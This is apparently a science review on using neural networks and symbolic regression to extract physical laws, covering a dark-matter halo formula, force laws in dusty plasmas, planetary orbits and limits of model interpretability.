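| (10.7y − 15.5mx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59my − 15.5mx)/r² | 16 | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| (4.55my − 15.5mx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Going from complexity 14 to 16 divides the error by 5.3. The natural logarithm of 5.3 is 1.67, and dividing that by the two added units of complexity gives 0.84, the highest score. The formula at complexity 16 has the right form. The horizontal part of a 1/r force is proportional to mx/r² and the vertical part to my/r², so a mixture of the two is the force measured along a tilted axis, as the argument about linear functions predicts. The runner-up omits the vertical part.

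The score is a rule of thumb. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) identifies three such choices in the usual approach: how to measure error, how to measure complexity, and how to pick a formula from the resulting list. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) instead uses the minimum description length principle, which also penalizes formulas whose constants need many digits to fit well. The choice of rule matters more for dark matter than for the 1/r force, because there was no known formula to check the result against.

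### Tests on known forces

To test the method, Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles and trained networks to predict their accelerations. They reported whether PySR could recover four kinds of force (electric, spring, 1/r and 1/r²), each in two and three dimensions, from four versions of the network.

| Version of the network | Limit on the messages | Forces recovered |
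|---|---|---|
| Standard | None (100 numbers) | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | Only as many numbers as the space has dimensions | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 100 random variables, with a penalty for departing from pure noise | 4 of 8 |

The standard network's predictions were about as accurate as those of the bottleneck and L1 versions, but the true forces accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in its main message components, compared with at least 94 per cent in the bottleneck version. For charged particles in three dimensions, the L1 network made the most accurate predictions of any version, even though its messages had almost no linear relation to the force.

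Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a network represents forces in a form people can read. Whether the forces appeared depended largely on the structure people imposed, and the most successful version required them to know the number of dimensions in advance. The tests also used simulations with known laws. Researchers have since tried similar methods on real planetary orbits and on particles in a laboratory plasma.

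### The halo formula

For the cosmology test, the team used one simulation of the present-day Universe containing 215,854 halos and linked halos within about 150 million light years of each other. The network had to predict each halo's overdensity, which is the smoothed density of matter at its centre minus the average density, divided by the average. An overdensity of 0 means average density, and 1 means twice the average.

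Only one of the 100 numbers in each message stayed active. Practically everything the network used about a neighbour had to pass through that number, so there is little doubt that the network relied on it. The distilled formula, with its fitted constants, is:

overdensity ≈ −0.156 + S / (3.80 + 0.0809M)

S = the sum, over all neighbours, of (0.438 + m) / (7.06 + (15.5d)^20.3)

M is the halo's mass, m is a neighbour's mass and d is that neighbour's distance from the halo. The sum S measures how much matter surrounds the halo. Heavier neighbours add more to S, and the constant 0.438 means even a very light neighbour adds something. A halo with no neighbours has S = 0 and a predicted overdensity of −0.156, slightly below average.

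The exponent of 20.3 makes a neighbour's contribution drop from nearly full to nearly zero over a narrow range of distances. The contribution falls to half its maximum at a certain radius. At 20 per cent less than that radius it is about 99 per cent of the maximum, and at 20 per cent more it is only about 2 per cent. In effect, the formula counts the halos inside a sphere and ignores the rest. The density it predicts is itself smoothed over a region, so this sharp edge may partly reflect how the researchers defined the target.

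The last term is the halo's own mass, which reduces the effect of the neighbours. In the units of these constants, a neighbour of mass 10 well inside the sphere adds 10.438 / 7.06 = 1.48 to S. This raises the central halo's predicted overdensity by 1.48 / 4.61 = 0.32 if that halo also has mass 10, but by only 0.12 if it has mass 100.

The hand-made formula multiplies the total mass of all neighbours within 20 distance units by a factor that increases with the halo's own mass. It therefore gives a heavier halo in the same surroundings a higher estimate, while the extracted formula gives it a lower one. Cranmer and colleagues thought it made physical sense that nearby and heavy neighbours matter more, and they connected the extracted formula with a known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment. They found the other differences from the hand-made formula harder to explain.

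The extracted formula had a mean absolute error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-made one and 0.421 for a constant guess. Some of the improvement may come from the radius, which was free to vary in the extracted formula but fixed at 20 units in the hand-made one. The team repeated the analysis without masses and got a similar formula in which the relative speed of two halos replaces the neighbour's mass. Its error was 0.120, about the same as the hand-made formula's.

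In a further test, the team hid the densest 20 per cent of halos, those with an overdensity above 1, and trained a new network on the rest. Distilling that network gave a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants using only the remaining halos.

| | Error on halos used in training | Error on hidden dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

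The formula was much more accurate than the network on the dense halos, which were held out of training, but less accurate on the training halos. The network may have learned something real about ordinary halos that the formula leaves out, or it may have fitted noise. Comparing their errors on new halos of ordinary density would help distinguish these possibilities. The dense halos came from the same simulation as the training halos, so the test shows that the formula extrapolates to higher densities, but not that it holds for other simulations or the real Universe.

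### What cosmologists did next

Cranmer and colleagues planned to interpret the formula in a later astrophysics study. No such study seems to have appeared, and there is little sign that cosmologists have used the formula. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) still cites it as the discovery of a previously unknown empirical relationship.

Cosmologists took up the method. *Inferring halo masses with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) called a distilled formula desirable but left it to future work, partly because making a network sparse enough for distillation can make it less accurate. Shao, de Santi and colleagues distilled formulas for Ω_m, the share of the Universe's energy density that consists of matter, in *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023). They trained a graph network on the positions and speeds of halos in simulations run with one computer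 code, then fitted formulas to its parts. The network inferred Ω_m to within about 6 per cent in simulations from six different codes, and the formulas were about as accurate.

After adjusting one constant, Shao and colleagues could also apply the formulas to simulated galaxies from five more codes that make different assumptions about how galaxies form. This is a stronger test than the one for the halo formula, since a quirk of one code would probably not carry over to the others. The formulas rely on the relative speeds of neighbouring halos about 6 million light years apart. Shao and colleagues speculate that the formulas may reflect a fundamental relationship between Ω_m and how matter is arranged and moves.

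### Who chooses the variables

A critic could object that people had done the hardest part before the search for a formula began. The halo formula contains masses and distances, which cosmologists already had, and the halos themselves come from a human procedure for grouping simulated matter. In the force tests, the team also gave the search ready-made displacements and distances to make it easier.

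Recent work supports this objection. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that scientific observations often arrive as images or other raw measurements, and that finding the right variables in them is a central part of discovery. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods which choose from a fixed library of terms fail when the true equation contains a term outside it.

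Symbolic distillation can still produce new quantities from existing ones, such as the sum S, but it is much less useful when nobody has measured the right quantities to start from.

### Variables without names

Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to find the state variables of physical systems automatically in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2022 as "Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data". A system's state variables are the smallest set of quantities that fully describes its condition at a given moment. The researchers used videos of nine physical systems to try to determine how many each needs. A video frame of a swinging pendulum contained 49,152 numbers, but the arm's angle and angular velocity are enough to describe its state.

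They first trained a network to predict the next two video frames from the previous two, passing the information through a much shorter list of numbers. Each moment in the video corresponds to a point in the space of such lists. To count the variables, they measured how quickly the number of nearby points grows with distance. If one variable describes the system, the points lie along a line, and doubling a small distance doubles the number of points within it. With two variables the number quadruples, and with four it grows sixteenfold. A second network then compressed each list to the estimated number of variables.

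A double pendulum has four state variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the method estimated 4.7 variables, which the team considered close enough. Two of the four variables the method produced loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

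These unnamed variables could be combinations of familiar quantities, which is a simpler explanation than that they are concepts people lack. If two numbers a and b fully describe a system, then so do a + b and a − b, or any other set of numbers from which a and b can be recovered. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate familiar quantities from all four variables together. It recovered the angles of the arms with an error of about 10 degrees, so the variables contained at least some familiar information.

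Follow-up work supports that explanation. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, Zhang and Lipson (2024) found that the original variables often jumped between neighbouring frames. They penalised such jumps and trained the network to predict how its variables would change. PySR could then express the new variables as formulas in the usual angles. For a single pendulum, these formulas had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.34 for the original variables.

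A preference for smoothness makes the variables easier to read because many of the quantities people use change smoothly. Other useful variables may not, and this penalty would make them harder to find. It also doesn't supply names for unfamiliar systems. Zhang and Lipson had no standard quantities to compare with the variables for a lava lamp, a fire or an air dancer, the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships. Even the number of variables was uncertain for these systems:

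| System | Known number | Columbia Engineering | Original method, rerun by Zhang and Lipson | Zhang and Lipson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Air dancer | Unknown | 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Fire | Unknown | 24 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

Chen and colleagues therefore answer only part of the objection. A program can find a compact set of variables without being given any, but the set may be one of many equivalent ones, and people may not be able to tell what the variables mean.

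### Distillation in 2026

SymTorch, software that Tan and colleagues released in 2026, makes distillation easier to apply to other kinds of network. It records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part, runs PySR on them, and can replace the part with a formula while the rest of the network continues to train. The team repeated the force tests with a method that gradually removes unneeded message components. This method recovered all the forces they tested without anyone specifying the number of dimensions.

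They also tried a case where the useful variables were hidden. They mixed the three variables of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions trace a chaotic path with two lobes, into a much longer list of measurements. The network learned to compress the list, and distillation produced formulas for the motion. These differed from the original equations, partly because the network had learned different coordinates, but they reproduced the two lobes. Much as in the dark matter test, the network was more accurate on the training path, while the formulas were more accurate on average over 200 new paths.

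In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) search for useful combinations of the supplied variables before looking for the whole formula. Their program, NestyNet-SR, trains a network and examines its derivatives, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the inputs. If the effect of changing one input never depends on another, the formula can be split into a sum of two simpler parts. Other patterns show which variables can be combined. For a formula containing √(x² + y² + z²), the program can detect that x, y and z matter only through x² + y² + z² and treat that sum as a single variable. NestyNet-SR was the first program to recover all 120 equations in a standard set of physics formulas from noiseless data.

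Ibata and colleagues also gave the program data on the separate components of ordinary matter in real galaxies. The program combined them into the gravitational acceleration that this matter would produce, a quantity astronomers already use. It also recovered the known relationship between that acceleration and the galaxies' observed motion, though more than one formula fitted the relationship. This partly answers the objection about variables, because the program built the useful quantity itself, but from measurements that people had chosen.

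In *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (November 2026), Yao, Reuter and Xu automated another human choice, the layout of the graph network, by searching for it. They applied the method to chemistry and materials, where shorter formulas were less accurate. For the energy with which complex molecules bind to metal surfaces, the network's typical error was 0.19 electronvolts. The most accurate distilled version had an error of 0.23 but contained 1,912 coefficients and correction terms, and a version with 801 had an error of 0.27. Even the smaller version is far too long for anyone to use as a concept, so the team pruned it further.

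The band gap of caesium lead iodide, a solar-cell material, determines what light it absorbs. The pruned formula linked this band gap to the most extreme bond lengths and orientations in the crystal. Yao and colleagues treat such relationships as hypotheses for further testing.

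## Forces between particles in a dusty plasma

The halo formula came from a simulated universe, which supplied exact positions and masses for every halo. Laboratory data are noisier, and often nobody knows the right answer. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on the measured motion of small plastic spheres in a plasma and worked out the forces between them. The Emory University team published the final version in PNAS in 2025. They examined the forces that the trained networks predicted and compared them with existing theory, rather than using symbolic distillation.

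### Why the forces are unequal

A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have split into negative electrons and positive ions. A dusty plasma also contains small solid particles, like those in Saturn's rings or the soot in wildfire smoke. Electrons move faster than ions, so at first more of them hit each particle, and it becomes negatively charged. The growing charge repels electrons and attracts ions until the particle collects negative and positive charge at the same rate. The spheres in the Emory experiments were about a hundredth of a millimetre across and carried the charge of roughly 10,000 electrons. They floated about 5 millimetres above a negatively charged electrode, which repelled them strongly enough to balance gravity.

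Ions stream down past the particles towards the electrode. Each particle's charge bends the ions' paths so that they bunch up beneath it, forming a region of positive charge called an ion wake. When one particle floats higher than another, its wake can attract the lower particle, while the lower particle repels the upper one. Physicists call these forces non-reciprocal. Newton's third law still holds for the whole system because the flowing ions carry the missing momentum. Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* compares the particles to two boats whose wakes affect each other differently depending on whether they travel side by side or one behind the other.

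Physicists already knew about this effect but lacked precise measurements of it. A probe large enough to measure the plasma also disturbs it. *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning*, a doctoral dissertation (Yu, 2024), reports that direct measurements of a particle's charge were accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

### Three networks for three forces

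The team tracked the particles by sweeping a thin sheet of laser light up and down through the chamber while a high-speed camera took pictures. Each sweep produced a stack of images at different heights, which gave every particle's position in three dimensions 200 times a second. The five experiments used between 9 and 18 particles, drawn from batches of three sizes. A magnet inside the electrode made the ions swirl and kept the particles moving, so pairs passed each other at many distances.

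Yu and colleagues assumed that three things determine a particle's horizontal acceleration:

acceleration = pushes from the other particles + push from the surroundings − drag coefficient × velocity

The team used a separate neural network for each part and restricted each network's inputs. To let the networks distinguish large particles from small ones, the team used each particle's average height as a size label, because heavier particles float lower.

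| Network | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Horizontal distance between two particles, both heights, both size labels | Push of one particle on the other, divided by the mass of the particle it acts on |
| Surroundings | The particle's position and size label | Push from electric fields and flowing ions, divided by the particle's mass |
| Drag | The particle's size label | Drag coefficient |

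This design assumes that particles interact in pairs, that the horizontal force between two particles points along the line joining them and does not depend on the pair's horizontal position, and that drag is proportional to velocity. The networks had to learn how the force varies with distance, height and size, and the two particles in a pair could exert forces of different strengths on each other. The team left out vertical forces because gravity and the electric field are about 100 times stronger than the other forces and would have obscured them.

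The team trained the three networks together until their combined output matched the measured accelerations. Calculating acceleration from position means differentiating twice, which greatly amplifies small tracking errors. The team avoided this by averaging the equation over 0.08-second windows with a smooth weighting function. Integration by parts then moves the derivatives from the noisy positions onto the weighting function, whose derivatives are known exactly.

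The team divided each recording into ten stretches, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every stretch had been the test. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared accelerations. R² ranged from 0.991 to 0.996 across the five experiments, so a typical error was less than 10 per cent of a typical acceleration.

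### Weighing the particles twice

A high R² means only that the sum of the three parts is accurate. In a steady swirl, for example, a particle's velocity depends on its position, so overestimates of the push from the swirling ions and of the drag could cancel out. Yu makes a related point about epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions accurately even though they placed the Earth at the centre. To check the parts separately, the team estimated each particle's mass in two ways.

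The first estimate of mass uses the drag network. An established law gives the drag coefficient of a small sphere in argon as 12.2 times the gas pressure in pascals divided by the sphere's diameter in micrometres. The diameter can therefore be calculated from the drag coefficient, and the mass from the diameter and the density of the plastic. This is a sensitive test because mass depends on the cube of the diameter, so a drag coefficient 10 per cent too high would make the mass about 25 per cent too low.

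The second estimate uses the interaction network. Two particles at the same height should push each other equally hard, so the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses. For one pair the ratio was 2.6. The team fitted a formula to all pairs at once to get each particle's relative mass, then set the scale by making the average for the largest spheres match the manufacturer's figure of 1.65 nanograms.

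The two sets of masses agreed closely in all five experiments. They are not completely independent, because the networks were trained on the same accelerations and used the same size labels. But the networks have separate weights, and nothing in the design forces their masses to agree. The close agreement therefore makes it unlikely that large errors in one force were hiding errors in another.

### Charge and screening length

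Orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, the standard account of how particles acquire charge, implies that particles of different sizes at the same place in the plasma reach the same voltage. A sphere's charge at a given voltage is proportional to its diameter, and its mass is proportional to the cube of its diameter. So charge should be proportional to the cube root of mass.

A second assumption concerns how the plasma weakens the repulsion between particles. In the standard formula, two particles a distance ρ apart repel each other with a force of

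(A/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

where A is proportional to the product of their charges and λ is the screening length. If λ is 0.5 millimetres, particles 1 millimetre apart repel each other with about 41 per cent of the force they would exert in empty space. If λ is 1 millimetre, the figure is 74 per cent.

The usual derivation makes λ depend only on the temperature and density of the plasma. It assumes that the electrical energy between a particle and a nearby ion is much smaller than the ion's thermal energy. Yu checked this for a particle with a charge of 15,000 electrons, a screening length of 1 millimetre and an ion half a millimetre away. Both energies came to about 0.026 electronvolts, so the assumption fails in this case.

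The team fitted the standard formula to the interaction network's output for pairs at equal heights. This gave them the charges, masses and screening lengths.

| Relationship | Standard assumption | Emory result |
|---|---|---|
| Charge and mass, at the same height | Charge is proportional to mass^0.33 | Charge is proportional to mass^p, with p between 0.30 and 0.80 and higher at higher gas pressure |
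| Screening length and particle size | No dependence on size | Longer for larger particles, varying almost threefold between pairs |

The largest spheres had 1.6 times the diameter of the smallest and about 4.1 times their mass. They would carry 1.6 times the charge under the old rule and 3.1 times the charge with an exponent of 0.80.

Yu and colleagues could not explain the change in the exponent. Collisions between ions and neutral atoms become more common at higher pressure, but they should reduce the charge on larger particles and so push the exponent below a third. The trend comes from five experiments at only three pressures (0.75, 1.00 and 1.20 pascals), and the number of particles and the plasma conditions varied too. *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, a 2023 conference abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues, had reported a single new law with an exponent of 0.74,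 which the later range replaced.

To check whether the method itself could have caused these departures from theory, the team simulated 15 particles that followed the old theory and analysed them the same way. They recovered an exponent of 0.31, close to the true value of 1/3, and the screening length barely changed with particle size. This is good evidence that the method does not create such large deviations. It also suggests that the exponent of 0.30 from the lowest-pressure experiment is compatible with the old theory.

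Comparing light and heavy particles at the same height may weaken the analysis, because they normally float at different heights. In the 15-particle experiment, the comparison height was about 0.2 millimetres below the average height of two light particles and 0.2 millimetres above that of two heavy ones. Particles' heights typically varied by only 0.12 millimetres around their averages, so the network probably had few measurements to learn from at the comparison height. Vertical movement was smallest, at 0.033 millimetres, in the experiment at the highest pressure, which also gave the highest exponent. That exponent may therefore depend more on extrapolation than the others do.

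The standard screening formula describes two charged particles, but the measured force includes their ion wakes. In the simulation, wakes reduced the fitted screening length, λ, from its true value of 0.8 millimetres to about 0.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger particles may have wakes of a different shape or strength, which could make the fitted length depend on particle size even though screening by the plasma itself does not. If so, the finding describes the effective force between particles and their wakes, and λ is a convenient summary of that force.

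### Familiar quantities, unfamiliar relationships

Physicists had defined mass, charge and screening length long before this study. The new results are relationships between these concepts. They are easy to state, and a plasma physicist can understand them at once, but nobody had yet found them. Some are less novel than others. Researchers expected non-reciprocal forces, and earlier experiments on vibrating particles had already reported that screening length increases with particle size. The changing charge exponent is the most surprising result and the least understood.

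The researchers obtained charge and screening length by fitting a human formula to the forces the network predicted, not by finding them inside the network. Neither quantity is an input or an output. They used the trained network as a measuring instrument that could estimate how particles of different sizes would interact at the same height, which is hard to arrange in the laboratory. The study therefore shows that people can learn something new from a trained model, but it gives little evidence about whether the model had concepts of its own.

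Some of the network's apparent findings follow from its design, so a sceptic could say that the researchers had decided most of the answer when they designed it. When two nearly identical particles are at the same height, the interaction network receives almost the same inputs for both, so it must predict nearly equal pushes. Equal pushes between particles of different sizes are more informative, because the network could have predicted otherwise, and so are unequal pushes between particles at different heights. For one pair of similar particles separated vertically by 0.15 millimetres, the upper one felt about twice the push of the lower one at the closest distance. With a separation of 0.3 millimetres, the lower one was attracted to the upper one instead of pushed away.

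Because the network adds up forces between pairs, it also cannot represent, and so cannot discover, a third particle changing how two others interact. Such effects are plausible, since the positions of neighbouring particles affect a particle's charge and the shape of its wake (Howe, Matthews and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*). The high R² suggests that these effects were small in the Emory experiments, or that the pair forces absorbed them.

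The Emory team replies that the structure makes the results readable. They had little data compared with the makers of chatbots, and a general-purpose network might have predicted the motion without separating drag from interaction. According to Emory University, the four researchers met weekly for more than a year to design a network that would obey the necessary rules but could still find something unexpected. Justin Burton, one of the senior authors, said that the method is "not a black box". That fairly describes the three outputs, each of which is a force or coefficient that physicists can compare with theory, but the calculations inside each network remain as opaque as in any other.

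### The response from plasma physicists

The study won a 2026 Cozzarelli Prize in mathematical and physical sciences, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). PNAS gives the prize each year to six research teams for outstanding papers in the journal.

No other laboratory seems to have repeated the measurements or published a challenge to them. Burton's laboratory has continued to study non-reciprocal forces. In *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small, orderly clusters of particles sometimes burst into disordered motion without an outside trigger. In simulations, non-reciprocal forces produced these bursts at realistic levels of noise, while reciprocal forces produced them only at unrealistically high levels. But the particles were nearly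 identical, and the simulations used a single screening length of 0.45 millimetres, so this work does not test the findings about size.

Howe and colleagues, at Auburn and Baylor universities, note that neural networks are often called black boxes and propose instead building an equation of motion directly from a few terms chosen from a library of candidates. So far they have tested this on simulations of two particles. The equation would be easier to read than a network, but Yu argues that the equations governing real experiments may not fit such a library.

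Physicists also still use the old charging theory. In *Horizontal component of the ion drag force in a plasma sheath* (November 2026), Jaiswal, Khrapak and Aguirre used OML theory to calculate a charge of about 30,000 electrons for particles in xenon, at pressures within the range of the Emory experiments. They do not cite the Emory study. All their particles were the same size, so their work could not show whether charge increases with mass the way the theory predicts.

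## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

Nobody knew the correct force law for the dusty plasma, but physicists have known the law for planets since the seventeenth century. Planetary motion is therefore a good test of whether a network that predicts a system well has also learned the law behind it. Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict its path. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls any two bodies together:

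force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. Two teams trained networks on orbits and then used the symbolic regression program PySR to look for this formula. One team recovered it, and the other got five different wrong formulas.

### Newton's law from 31 bodies

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained and tested a model on the motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons from 1980 to 2013, in half-hour steps. The first 30 years, about 526,000 snapshots, were for training and the last three for testing. The data came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they already follow the known law and are much less noisy than raw telescope measurements.

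As in the dark matter study, the team trained a graph network and distilled its edge function into a formula, but they built in much more physics. For each pair of bodies, the edge function received the displacement between them and one adjustable number for each body, and returned a force on one of them. The network applied an equal and opposite force to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It added the forces on each body and divided the total by that body's number to get its acceleration, as in Newton's second law.

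The network had to learn the masses. Lemos and colleagues gave each body a number, fixed the Sun's at 1, and let training adjust the other 30. These numbers behave like masses because the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, the same principle the Emory team used to weigh its plasma particles. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole solar system at random during training so that the network would not favor any direction, and used logarithmic scales because the distances and forces vary enormously.

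In the three test years, the squared relative error of the predicted accelerations averaged about 0.2 per cent, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 per cent. The team then ran PySR on 500 examples of the edge function's inputs and outputs, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best score was:

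force = −G × m₁ × m₂ × (displacement) / r³

This is Newton's law with the direction included. The displacement has length r, so dividing it by r³ leaves a strength proportional to 1/r².

The learned masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the team replaced the edge function with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others. Gravity pulls on a planet in proportion to its mass, so the mass cancels out of the planet's own acceleration and can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so the data contain little information about their masses.

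Orbits calculated from the network drifted from the true ones after several months, while orbits calculated from the formula stayed closer. A formula that only copied the network would probably have reproduced its errors, so this is good evidence that the formula describes the solar system itself.

### A transformer trained on simulated orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a more general kind of network, the transformer, which is the design behind most language models. They trained it to predict the next position in a sequence from the earlier ones. Each sequence listed 1,000 positions in a simulated system with one star and up to ten planets, observed either weekly or every six months. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. The team divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where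 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences.

The transformer predicted orbits very well, with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach when planets move only a little between observations, so it is more informative to compare the transformer with a guess that the planet stays where it is. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the guess's one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

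Vafa and colleagues used an "inductive bias probe" to find out what the transformer had learned. They briefly retrained the whole model on a small new task and examined how it extrapolated, whereas an ordinary probe only reads activations. They created 100 such tasks, whose answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities used in Newtonian mechanics. A model that had organized orbits by these quantities should treat similar states alike, but the transformer often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

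The team also retrained the transformer to predict forces. Given 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran PySR on its predictions for five random samples of 1,000 points. Each formula below gives the force up to a constant factor.

| Sample | Formula recovered |
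|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

### Why a fitted formula need not be a law

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance. They also can't vary by more than a factor of 1.9, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. The true force weakens almost 20,000-fold when a planet is moved from 0.3 to 42 AU, the range of orbit sizes in the simulations.

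PySR returns its best-scoring formula even when none fits well. The five samples also came from the same test set, and the retrained transformer was the same each time. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. More likely, its predictions follow no short formula, and PySR returned a different poorly fitting one each time.

As a check, Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and distances. PySR recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions follow the law. But this predictor had an advantage over the transformer, which could hardly have worked out a planet's mass from the positions because that mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star. The team reduced this problem by including two true force values from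 every test system in the training data, since only the distance changes along an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their motion. PySR then returned m₁/e^r, which is still wrong.

A formula that closely fits a model's outputs may still fail outside the range of those outputs. The Earth's distance from the Sun, r, varies between 0.983 and 1.017 AU, and over that range the formula 3 − 2r matches the inverse-square law, 1/r², to within 0.1 per cent. At the distance of Mars, 1.52 AU, the inverse-square law gives 0.43 but the formula gives −0.04, which would mean that the Sun pushes Mars away. Besides fitting the sample, a law has to hold outside it and predict what happens when someone changes the masses or distances.

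Sometimes the available experiments can't identify the law. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) tests for this in simulated worlds by fitting a rival mechanism to the true world's predictions across 65 permitted experiments, then checking whether the two sets of predictions differ by more than the noise in any experiment. If they don't, a good fit can't show which mechanism is correct.

### Predicting the next position without a force

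A planet on a circular orbit shows how a model can predict motion without calculating forces. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the planet moves 60 degrees between observations. Its horizontal position then goes 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and so on. Any steady circular motion follows this rule, in which k depends only on the angle per step:

next position = k × current position − previous position

The first three positions give k = (−0.5 + 1) / 0.5 = 1. The predicted next position is 1 × (−0.5) − 0.5 = −1, which is correct. The rule contains no masses or forces. On the same orbit, a planet twice as heavy would experience twice the force but produce the same sequence of positions, so training on positions alone doesn't require a network to distinguish the two planets.

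Elliptical orbits need a more complex rule, but the same approach works. If the star's position is known, three points are enough to determine the ellipse. The planets in the main simulations followed exact ellipses because they did not disturb one another.

Vafa and colleagues found clearer evidence of a shortcut in models they trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. When they retrained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A model that only has to predict moves can ignore differences between boards that don't affect which moves are legal.

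The graph network could not continue a curve, because it never received past positions.

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Displacements between bodies at one moment | All earlier positions in the sequence |
| Training target | Acceleration | Next position |
| Masses | One adjustable number per body | No separate place for them |
| Physics built in | Forces between pairs, Newton's second and third laws | None |
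| What PySR fitted | The network's internal force function | Outputs after retraining on forces |
| Result | Newton's law of gravitation | Five wrong formulas |

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because of the assumptions they built into the network. Its design assumed two of Newton's three laws of motion, though it still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. The result is therefore weak evidence that a network could discover mechanics from scratch.

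### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner and colleagues conclude from cases like the transformer that interpretability is about "the model, not the world". Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions but doesn't control how a network organizes what it learns. Even a perfect method for reading the transformer would reveal only its shortcuts. They think the main obstacle is that models often fail to learn the real mechanisms, and that researchers should design training to favour mechanisms that apply across many situations. They accept that researchers have found recognizable biological features in protein models, but give a second cautionary example from models of gene activity.

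Geneformer and scGPT were each trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million cells. Some genes regulate others by raising or lowering their activity. Biologists hoped to identify these relationships from the models' attention weights, which set how much the models use information about one gene when processing another. But two genes can be co-expressed, meaning active together, without either regulating the other, for instance when a third gene regulates both.

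*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared Geneformer's attention with experiments that suppressed one gene at a time and measured which others changed. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a changed gene above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Attention scored 0.704, and correlation with the suppressed gene's activity scored 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varied from cell to cell scored 0.881, even though this ignores which gene was suppressed. Predictions based on simple properties of single genes did not improve when attention was added.

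Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads, the units that calculate these weights. Removing the 50 heads that best matched known regulatory links left the score almost unchanged, at 0.701. Removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697.

These results have limits. In retinal cells, attention beat correlation, by 0.75 to 0.66, though it again added almost nothing to the single-gene properties. Kendiukhov also had no case with a known answer to show that the tests would detect regulation the model had learned. And attention is only one part of these models, so the knowledge could be elsewhere in them.

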